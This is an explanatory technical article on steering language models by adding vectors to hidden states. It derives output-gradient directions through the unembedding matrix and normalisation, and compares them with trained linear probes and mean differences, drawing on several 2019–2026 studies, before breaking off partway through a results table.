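# Steering language models with output gradients through the unembedding matrix, compared with trained linear probes

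## What are hidden states, logits and steering?

Steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state, the values it computes as it runs. The prompt and the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) places steering alongside the two better-known ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Leaving the vector out on the next run restores the model's original behaviour.

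The hard part is choosing the vector. Most methods derive it from labelled examples of the behaviour. One of them trains a small classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's internal states and uses the classifier's weights as the vector. Another approach requires no training. It starts from the words that should become more likely and works backwards through the model's weights to find the change in internal state that would raise their scores. Comparing the two requires some background on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns text into a prediction.

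### From a token to a prediction

A transformer takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units of its vocabulary, which can be words, fragments of words or single characters. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of the word "cat". A tokenizer replaces the word with a number, say 1777, and a lookup table replaces the number with a vector that the model learned in training. The model also encodes the token's position in the text. Each position then has its own vector, which the layers revise one after another while keeping the same number of entries.

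The hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. Much of the literature calls it the residual-stream state or an activation. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* on Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model with 26 layers and a hidden state of 2,304 entries.

A layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write one layer as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are

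$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{norm}(h')).$$

Here "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. Attn, the attention step, uses the hidden states at this position and all earlier ones, so it carries information from one word to another. FFN, the feed-forward step, uses only the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Each update is added to the hidden state, so a vector added at layer 10 is still one of the terms in the sum at the last layer, although it will also have changed the updates made by the layers in between.

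At the first layer the hidden state encodes little more than which token stands at that position. After the last layer, the model normalises it once more and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one score per token. Each is the dot product of that token's row with the normalised hidden state, so a token scores high when the state points along its row. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

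Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and after "The cat" the logits are 3 for "sleeps", 1 for "jumps" and 0 for "idea". The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "sleeps" is 2 higher than the logit for "jumps", which makes "sleeps" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely, whatever the logit for "idea" is. Researchers who want to favour one answer over another therefore usually work with the logit difference, which is one token's logit minus the other's, rather than a single logit.

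### Adding a vector

In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), additive steering replaces the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ with

$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. The model then carries on computing from the altered state. Someone who has a vector in hand still has to settle the layer, the position and the strength, and results can depend heavily on all of them.

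The layer where the push is added determines how much of the network acts on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering at layer 40, halfway up the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer a little under halfway up in each of three models. A push added after the last layer would pass through only the final normalisation and $W_U$, so its effect on the logits would be easy to work out. The earlier the layer, the more nonlinear computation lies between the push and the output.

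Position is the choice of which tokens' hidden states receive the vector. A reported steering strength means little without it, because the strength at which outputs break down depends on position. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four options and recorded the lowest strength at which most outputs turned into nonsense. This limit was 50 in their Gemma model and 80 in Llama, whether they steered only the last prompt token or all the output tokens and none of the prompt. In both models, it was 5 when they steered every prompt token and 3 when they steered the prompt and output together.

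The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether steering pushes towards the concept or away from it, and a run at $\alpha = 0$ serves as the control. The size of $\alpha$ is harder to choose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that as $\alpha$ grows the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, with tokens unrelated to the concept peaking earlier than related ones. They saw the same rise and fall in real language models. At intermediate strengths, the text expresses the concept and still reads well. At extreme strengths, normalisation makes everything except the steering vector negligible, so the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$ whatever the prompt.

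Steering can start to work abruptly as its strength increases. Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma 2-2B-it to stop wrapping its JSON output in code-fence marks. The marks appeared on every query at strengths below 2.5 and on no queries above 3.5, though a push of 3.5 was only 0.6% of the hidden state's length. Because hidden states differ greatly in length between models, Sadeghi and Becker multiply the push by the length of the state it acts on. They still needed strengths ten times smaller for Gemma 3 than for Llama 3.1 or Qwen3.5.

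### Gradients and Jacobians

A gradient describes how a single number responds to small changes in many inputs. If $s$ is a score that depends on a hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries, the gradient lists how fast $s$ rises per unit increase in each entry:

$$\nabla_h s = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_d}\right), \qquad s(h + \alpha v) \approx s(h) + \alpha\, \nabla_h s \cdot v.$$

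The second formula holds for small $\alpha$. If the hidden state has two entries and the gradient is $(2, -1)$, raising the first entry by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by about 0.1. The gradient has as many entries as the hidden state, so it can be used as a steering vector.

A Jacobian does the same job when the output is a vector. It is a table of slopes, with one row for each output entry and one column for each input entry. The Jacobian that matters most for steering links an earlier hidden state to the final one:

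$$J = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \Delta h_{\text{final}} \approx J\,\Delta h_\ell.$$

For Gemma 2-2B-it, the Jacobian would have 2,304 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 5.3 million slopes. When a function outputs a single number, its Jacobian has only one row, which is the gradient written as a row vector (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). If the layers returned their input unchanged, the Jacobian would be the identity matrix, $J = I$.

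A push at one position can reach later positions through attention, so there is a separate Jacobian for each pair of a source position and the same or a later position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines its Jacobians this way and then averages them. The slopes also change with the prompt, because they describe the network around one particular hidden state.

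In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) extend the calculation to the logits. They write the change in the logits as $\Delta z \approx J_h v$, where their $J_h$ already includes the final normalisation and $W_U$. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, computes the gradient of any chosen score by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers.

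### How far the predictions move

Any push that promotes one token takes probability from others, and a strong one disturbs predictions that have nothing to do with the concept. The usual measure of that disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, $p_0$, and with it, $p_T$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_i p_0(i)\,\log\frac{p_0(i)}{p_T(i)}.$$

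The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In the toy vocabulary, raising the logit of "jumps" from 1 to 2 lifts its probability from 0.11 to 0.26 and gives a divergence of 0.065 nats. Raising the logit to 3, level with "sleeps", doubles the increase but makes the divergence about five times as large, at 0.32 nats.

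This disproportion holds generally. Shafran and Geva derived that for small pushes the divergence grows with the square of $\alpha$, and their predictions closely matched the values they observed for 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's average error in predicting a million tokens of web text. Near $\alpha = 0$, that error rises roughly with the square of the strength in either direction, so steering always reduces the model's general accuracy, though a gentle push reduces it very little.

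A fair comparison of two steering vectors has to account for this disturbance, since a vector can look more effective simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker average the divergence over neutral sentences from Wikipedia and compare all vectors at the same average. This is only a partial control, because two vectors that disturb the model equally on neutral text can still differ in how much they disrupt the task itself.

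### Two ways to find the vector

A steering vector can come from a trained probe or an output gradient. To train a probe, the researcher gathers texts labelled by whether they show a concept, runs them through the model, and stores a hidden state $h$ from each. The researcher then fits a linear classifier with score $w \cdot h$ to separate the two groups, and uses its weight vector $w$ as the steering vector. The output gradient method starts with a choice of tokens to promote, usually with others to demote, and takes their logit difference as the score $s$. The steering vector is the gradient $\nabla_h s$ at the layer to be steered, which gives the direction that raises the chosen tokens.

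The probe mainly requires data, though a modest amount can be enough. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used 50 positive and 50 negative machine-written samples per concept. Sadeghi and Becker used existing datasets, such as true and false answers to trivia-style questions for truthfulness and favourable and unfavourable Yelp reviews for sentiment. The same stored states also yield a simpler vector, the mean difference, which is the average state with the concept minus the average without it. It requires labels but no classifier, and it is a standard alternative to the probe in steering experiments.

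An output gradient needs no labelled texts, but someone has to choose which tokens represent the concept. The choice is fairly obvious for sentiment and refusal, but much less clear for a trait such as a tendency to flatter. For refusal, Galeone and colleagues promoted openers such as "No" and "cannot" over "Yes" and "The". They took the direction directly from the rows of $W_U$, which is the simplest case because it ignores every layer between the hidden state and the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) accounts for these layers by taking gradients of the score differences between the answer letters A, B and C with respect to an earlier hidden state.

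Using a probe requires access to the model's hidden states, and using the gradient also requires access to its weights. A user who can only send prompts to a company's server can't use either method.

The more important difference is in what each method optimises. A probe is trained to classify labelled texts, so it can score perfectly by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Its training does not test what happens when the direction is added back into the model. For example, Galeone and colleagues found that hidden states in Gemma 2-2B-it perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, yet adding the mean difference between the two groups made the model fabricate more answers. The gradient method targets the output directly, but raising the score for "cannot" does not guarantee a refusal. The comparison therefore depends on whether a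 direction that reveals a concept in the hidden state also changes what the model writes.

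## How does the unembedding matrix give a steering direction without training?

The output-gradient direction is easiest to derive at the end of the model, where only the unembedding matrix $W_U$ separates the hidden state from the logits. Let $n$ be the final hidden state after normalisation and $w_t$ the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. The token's logit is $z_t = w_t \cdot n$, so its gradient with respect to $n$ is $w_t$. This row is already among the model's weights, so it needs no further training, and it is the same for every prompt. Among changes to $n$ of equal Euclidean length, one in the direction of $w_t$ raises $z_t$ the most, though a different measure of size would favour a different direction.

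### Choosing the score

Researchers can also take the gradient of a logit difference or of a log-probability:

$$\nabla_n (z_a - z_b) = w_a - w_b, \qquad \nabla_n \log p_t = w_t - \sum_j p_j\, w_j.$$

For a logit difference, the gradient is one row minus the other and again does not depend on the prompt.

The log-probability formula comes from differentiating $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the log-sum term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, so the gradient is $w_t$ minus the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This direction changes with the prompt, because it pushes against the tokens the model currently gives high probability. It also shrinks as $p_t$ approaches 1, because the average row approaches $w_t$ and the two cancel. Training algorithms use the same expression with its sign reversed, because they minimise a loss rather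 than maximise a log-probability. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026), for instance, subtracts a one-hot vector for the correct token from the predicted probabilities, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix.

A model with two-entry states and three tokens shows how the choice matters. Let the unembedding rows be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and let the final normalised state be $(1,2)$. The logits are 1, 2 and 3, so the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The direction that favours the first token over the second is the difference of their rows, $(1,-1)$, which takes no account of the third token. Adding it changes the state to $(2,1)$ and the logits to 2, 1 and 3. The first token is now more likely than the second, but the third is still the most likely, with exactly the same probability as before.

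The log-probability gradient for the first token is about $(0.24, -0.91)$. Moving the state along it mainly lowers the second entry, which the logits of both other tokens depend on. A push in this direction of the same length as $(1,-1)$ brings the logits to about 1.37, 0.63 and 2.00. The first token's probability rises to 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the logit-difference push. The third token's lead over the first shrinks from 2 to 0.63, but the third token remains the most likely.

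### A push at the last step is a fixed bias

Adding a multiple of one token's row to the final normalised state changes every logit in the vocabulary. For any token $v$,

$$z'_v = w_v \cdot (n + \alpha w_a) = z_v + \alpha\,(w_v \cdot w_a).$$

The added term contains no $n$, so it is the same in every context. Steering at this point is equivalent to adding a fixed number to each logit, which could be done without changing the hidden state. These numbers depend on the dot products between rows, so steering toward a target token also raises the logits of tokens whose rows point in a similar direction. In the three-token model, adding the first row raises the first and third logits by 1 each and leaves the second unchanged, so the first token becomes no more likely relative to the third.

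*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves this equivalence for any added vector and calls the result a soft word blacklist. It also shows that a fixed bias cannot, for example, turn a model that always writes "AB" into one that writes "AB" and "BA" equally often. The second model has to prefer A after B and B after A, but the bias is the same at both positions.

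### What normalisation changes

In practice, researchers usually add the vector before the final normalisation. All the architectures covered in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* use RMSNorm there, a method that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to the older LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides the state by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

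$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2} = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since $w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot h)$ equals $(\gamma \odot w_t) \cdot h$, we can apply the gains $\gamma$ to the row $w_t$ instead of to $h$, which gives an effective row $u_t = \gamma \odot w_t$.

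The division takes more care, because a push $\delta$ changes the divisor as well as the state. Applying the quotient rule to $h/\mathrm{rms}(h)$ gives a change of

$$\frac{\delta}{\mathrm{rms}(h)} - \frac{h\,(h\cdot\delta)}{d\,\mathrm{rms}(h)^3} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\left(I - \hat h \hat h^{\top}\right)\delta, \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

and the gradient of the logit with respect to the unnormalised state is therefore

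$$\nabla_h z_t = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\left(I - \hat h\hat h^{\top}\right)(\gamma \odot w_t).$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a vector that lies along $h$, so the gradient is orthogonal to the hidden state. Zhang and Sennrich showed that RMSNorm's output doesn't change when its input is multiplied by a positive constant. Scaling $h$ therefore leaves every logit unchanged, which is why the gradient has no component along $h$. Real implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which makes this very slightly inexact. LayerNorm behaves the same way once it has subtracted the mean of the entries, according to *Chaos in reason* (2026).

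Suppose the example's state $(1,2)$ is the state before normalisation, and both gains are 1. The row difference $(1,-1)$ has a component of $(-0.2,-0.4)$ along the state. Removing it leaves $(1.2,-0.6)$, which is orthogonal to $(1,2)$. The factor $1/\mathrm{rms}(h)$ then scales the effect without changing the direction. If the hidden state were twice as long, the same push would move the logits half as far, which is one reason to measure steering strength relative to the state's length. The push is also no longer exactly equivalent to a fixed bias. It still adds a fixed amount to each score before the division, but its effect on the logits depends on the state's length.

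Some researchers simplify the formula by treating the divisor as a constant. *Transforming Rank* (2026) defines an operation that does this. Its output is identical to RMSNorm's, but its Jacobian only rescales and removes no direction. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also hold the divisor fixed and use the effective row $u_t$, which has the advantage of being the same for every prompt. At the final state, this simplification does little harm, because the extra component along $h$ has no effect on the logits for a small push. Adding $u_t$ therefore raises the score as much as adding only its part orthogonal to $h$ would, but $u_t$ is longer, so it raises the score less per unit of length.

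In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested a direction that includes the normalisation. They gave four models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, sensor readings that contradicted what a user said, such as motion data for walking from a user who claimed to be sitting. The models chose one of four answer letters and, when the readings were raw numbers, nearly always chose the user's answer. The researchers subtracted the effective row for the user's letter from the row for the correct letter, removed the part along the hidden state, and added the resulting direction to the state. This corrected 80.2% of 802 wrong answers, while adding random vectors of the same length corrected none.

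The random pushes failed largely because the hidden state has 4,096 entries, and only about 3% of a random push's length falls within the few dimensions that separate the four answers. The experiment therefore confirms that the direction of the push matters, not just its size. The method is not a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know the correct letter to build the vector. The experiment also measured only the next token, which is what the gradient targets.

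### Going back to an earlier layer

At an earlier layer $\ell$ the Jacobian comes in, since a small push $\delta$ there changes the final state by about $J\delta$. If $g$ is the gradient at the final state, the score changes by

$$g \cdot (J\delta) = (J^{\top} g)\cdot \delta.$$

The gradient at layer $\ell$ is therefore $J^{\top} g$. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the direction for a logit difference is

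$$\nabla_{h_\ell}(z_a - z_b) = J^{\top}(w_a - w_b).$$

With normalisation, the effective rows replace the plain ones, and the scaling and projection come before multiplication by $J^\top$. Backpropagation computes the product without forming the full matrix, but it requires a backward pass through the layers above.

Setting $J = I$ gives the plain row difference. The logit lens makes the same assumption when it applies the final normalisation and $W_U$ to an intermediate hidden state to see which tokens it would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Using rows of $W_U$ as steering vectors at an earlier layer, as Galeone and colleagues did for refusal, also makes this assumption. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction to the hidden state, so it has to be trained.

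The assumption has some basis because each layer adds to the hidden state, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the derivative of what it adds. If the additions change little when the state changes, the product of the Jacobians over several layers stays near the identity. Murphy and Brostow point out that this happens in a network with random weights, where the rows of the unembedding matrix pass back through the layers almost unchanged.

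Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 language models from five families arrange the directions for 1,456 words, using a similarity score that is 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for matching ones. Between families, plain effective rows scored 0.64 on average, while directions carried back to a late layer through Jacobians averaged over many texts scored 0.78. The intermediate layers evidently add structure that different models share and that the unembedding rows lack. However, the score measures agreement between models, not how much better the Jacobian directions steer.

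A small example shows how badly the plain rows can fail. Keep the three tokens and the final normalised state $(1,2)$, ignore normalisation, and suppose the layers above the steering point have the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These layers swap the two entries and double one of them. The goal is again to raise the first token's logit relative to the second's. The layers turn the plain row difference $(1,-1)$ into $J(1,-1)^\top = (-1,2)^\top$ at the final state. The logit difference changes by $(1,-1)\cdot(-1,2) = -3$, so adding the row difference favours the second token instead of the first.

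The gradient is $J^{\top}(1,-1)^{\top} = (-2,1)^\top$. Adding it changes the final state by $(1,-4)$ and the logit difference by $+5$. The final state becomes $(2,-2)$ and the logits become 2, −2 and 0, so the first token now has the highest logit. The gradient push is somewhat longer than the plain one, but length does not explain the result, since the gradient push changes the logit difference by about $+2.2$ per unit of length and the plain push by about $-2.1$. The layers in this example are linear, so the predicted changes are exact, unlike those in a real transformer.

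### Earlier uses of gradients and output rows

Researchers were steering with output gradients before the term "steering vector" was common. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri and colleagues changed a GPT-2 model's cached attention keys and values, the stored results from earlier tokens that the model consults when it predicts the next one. One version of the method had no trained parameters. It used a list of keywords for a topic and followed the gradient of

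$$\log \sum_{i \in \text{keywords}} p_i.$$

At the final normalised state, this gradient would be the average unembedding row of the keywords minus the average row of the whole vocabulary, with both averages weighted by the model's probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues instead backpropagated it to the cached keys and values, typically taking 3 to 10 gradient steps per generated token. To keep the text fluent, they penalised KL divergence from the original predictions and mixed the steered probabilities with the unsteered ones.

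Human annotators judged that 46.9% of steered samples matched the intended topic, up from 11.1% without steering. Related words not on the list also became more common. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". However, the method calculated a new change for every token, so it produced no reusable vector.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for a fixed vector that would make a 12-layer GPT-2 write a given sentence. They started from a random vector, added it to the model's hidden states, and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as likely as possible. When the vector was added at layer 6 or 7 at every step, the model reproduced the sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. When it was added just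 before the unembedding matrix, the score was only 6.72. The researchers found this somewhat surprising and suggested that too little of the model lies above that point. A more specific reason is that adding a vector there is equivalent to adding a fixed logit bias, which favours the same words at every step and so cannot put them in order.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) later found a similar contrast between the last layer and the rest, using steering vectors trained for reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors added at most layers shifted the final hidden state in similar directions on average, but the vector added at the last layer shifted it in a clearly different direction.

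Optimising a vector over many steps also differs from taking a single gradient, because the result depends on the starting point and the training prompts. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Du and colleagues fitted steering vectors to a logit-difference objective several times, and the vectors pointed in different directions each time. They worked well on the training prompts but often much less well on new ones, probably because they had so many parameters. Steering one site in every layer of GPT2-XL took about 1.46 million parameters for a 19-token prompt.

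LM-Steer, a method from Han and colleagues, replaces each row $w_v$ of the unembedding matrix (which they call an output word embedding) with $w_v + \epsilon M w_v$, where $M$ is a square matrix learned from labelled texts. This adds $\epsilon\, n \cdot (M w_v)$ to the logit of $v$. Because the added term depends on $n$, the method can favour different words in different contexts, which a fixed bias cannot do. It needs training, but learns only about 0.2% as many parameters as the model has.

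The researchers also tested a learned fixed bias, which shows how much steering at the last step can do. On GPT-2 Large, they scored the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.270 with the fixed bias and 0.249 with LM-Steer, while the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.527 without steering. Sentiment was harder to steer. Starting from negative prompts, the fixed bias produced positive text 25.6% of the time, compared with 41.2% for LM-Steer. Toxicity may depend more on particular words, which a bias can suppress everywhere, whereas a word's sentiment often depends on the words around it.

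### Gradients that only select tokens

Some methods use output gradients without using the gradient as the steering vector. The clearest case is GrAInS, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, built for language models and for models that also take images. It starts with pairs of responses, one preferred and one not, and scores an input $x$ by the difference in their log-probabilities:

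$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x).$$

GrAInS then measures how much each input token contributes to this score. A plain gradient can be misleading because it may shrink when the model is confident, even if the token was decisive. GrAInS therefore uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradient at several points between a neutral input and the real one. The text experiments used five points and selected the three tokens that contributed most towards the preferred response and the three that contributed most against it.

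The method builds the steering vector from changes in hidden states. For each example, it replaces the three favourable tokens with neutral ones, runs the model again, and records how the last token's hidden state changes in each layer. It does the same for the three unfavourable tokens. Principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation in a set of vectors, then reduces each group of changes to one direction per layer. The steering vector is the direction for the favourable tokens minus the direction for the unfavourable ones. After adding this vector to a hidden state, the method scales the result back to the hidden state's original length.

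With 50 examples per dataset, GrAInS raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by 13.22 percentage points. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.12%, while a standard method based on mean differences lowered it by 17.78%. These results support using gradients to decide which tokens to compare, but they provide little evidence about the output-gradient direction, because GrAInS never adds that direction to the model. The vector it adds instead depends, like a probe, on labelled examples and the hidden states they produce.

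## What direction does a trained linear probe find?

Training a linear probe finds the weights $w$ whose score $w \cdot h$ best predicts the labels. Those weights depend on how far apart the two classes of hidden states $h$ lie and on how states with the same label vary. That variation may be unrelated to what changes the model's output.

### From labelled states to weights

Most probes are logistic regressions, which convert the score into a probability:

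$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $y=1$ marks a text with the concept, and $b$ sets the score at which the probability passes one half. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the current prediction for example $i$. An example that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently adds almost nothing to the sum.

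If the weights start at zero and the two classes are the same size, every $p_i$ is initially one half, and the sum is proportional to the mean difference, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Training therefore starts along the mean difference and moves away from it as the hard examples come to dominate the sum. Im and Li (2025) warn in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that this deviation can be large when there are few samples. They also prove that adding $\Delta\mu$ to every negative state brings those states closer to their positive partners, in mean squared error, than adding any other fixed vector. The proof covers how closely the hidden states match, not how the output changes.

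Where the drift ends is easiest to see in an idealised case. If both classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how states vary within a class, then the best logistic weights with unlimited data point along

$$w_{\text{Fisher}} = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

This is the Fisher discriminant. It needs no iterative training, only the two means and the covariance. Of all directions, it gives the largest gap between the class means, measured in standard deviations of the score within a class:

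$$\text{separation}(w) = \frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

Real probes are trained on far less data. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and when there are fewer examples than entries, some plane will usually split the training set perfectly. Logistic regression can then keep lowering its loss by lengthening $w$ indefinitely, so researchers add a penalty on the length. A heavy penalty keeps $w$ so short that every prediction stays near one half, which leaves its direction close to $\Delta\mu$. As the penalty vanishes, the direction approaches the normal of the maximum-margin separator, the plane with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Probes trained on the same data with different penalties can therefore give different steering vectors.

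### Reading is not the same as moving

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the discriminant a filter that cancels correlated noise. Suppose a concept raises the first entry of a two-entry state by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both entries have variance 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The discriminant then points along $(1, -0.8)$. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first, which raises the separation from 1 to 1.67 standard deviations. This direction is good for measuring the concept but makes less sense as a steering direction, because adding it to the state also lowers the second entry, which the concept does not change.

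Sadeghi and Becker state the general relation using a result that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 for brain imaging. To find the pattern in the data that a linear filter $w$ picks up, multiply the filter by the covariance of all the states, $\Sigma_h$. If a share $\pi$ of the examples has the concept, then $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, and for the discriminant

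$$\Sigma_h\, w_{\text{Fisher}} = \left(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\right)\Delta\mu.$$

The bracket is a scalar, so the discriminant's pattern is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, up to scale. The filter is used to detect the concept, while $\Delta\mu$ is the direction in which states with and without the concept differ on average.

A second example shows what this can cost in steering. Let the within-class covariance be $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so that the first entry is noisier than the second, and let $\Delta\mu = (2,1)$. The discriminant is

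$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (2/4,\; 1/1) = (0.5,\; 1).$$

The discriminant separates the classes by 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 1.21 for the mean difference. Suppose the rest of the model responds only to the first entry. A step of length 1 raises that entry by 0.45 along the discriminant and by 0.89 along the mean difference. The discriminant is the better probe but has about half the effect on the model, because it gives less weight to the first entry, which is noisy.

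If the model responded only to the second entry, the numbers would swap and the discriminant would steer twice as well. Which case applies depends on the layers above, so it can't be determined from the covariance of the hidden states. The algebra proves that the best direction for probing can differ from the best direction for steering, but experiments are needed to find out whether they differ in real models.

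### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

Earlier comparisons mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a continuous range of directions between a covariance-adjusted discriminant and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the covariance strongly affects the direction $w_\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the term $\lambda I$ outweighs the covariance and $w_\lambda$ turns towards $\Delta\mu$. In the example above, $\lambda = 2.5$ gives a separation of 1.33 and an effect of 0.73, both between their values at the two extremes of $\lambda$. The researchers measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry, because the same raw value has different effects in different models. $\tau$ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma. They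 used 13 values of $\lambda$ from $\tau/1000$ to $1000\tau$, as well as $\Delta\mu$ itself.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They measured probing by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance. They measured steering towards truthfulness by the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they ended each prompt with "Overall, the experience was" and measured how far steering shifted the odds from eight negative words to eight positive ones. An output gradient directly targets this kind of score.

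They held the side effect on neutral text fixed at a KL divergence between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept.

Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at much larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ moved the answer margin only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did.

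In Gemma, the clearest case, the mean difference barely separates the classes (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), yet adding it still steers the model.

Most of this pattern follows from assuming that only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects behaviour. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, so less than half of each push's length has any effect under this assumption. These directions disturb neutral text a little less per unit of length, so the fixed budget allows pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this is not enough to make up for the lost length. The resulting predictions correlated at 0.91 or better with the measured steering curves in all six combinations of model and concept. They were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where the rest of the push evidently helped, and too low throughout in Gemma.

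### How stable is the best steering direction?

Sentiment at first looked like a partial exception because the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% on held-out reviews. However, the probe's texts contained the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts for probing and steering. They did the same for truthfulness, where the steering prompt had included an instruction that the probe's text lacked.

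The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of $\Delta\mu$. The researchers chose the "best" direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept | Model | At $\tau$, original texts | At $\tau$, matched texts | Best, original texts | Best, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
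| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
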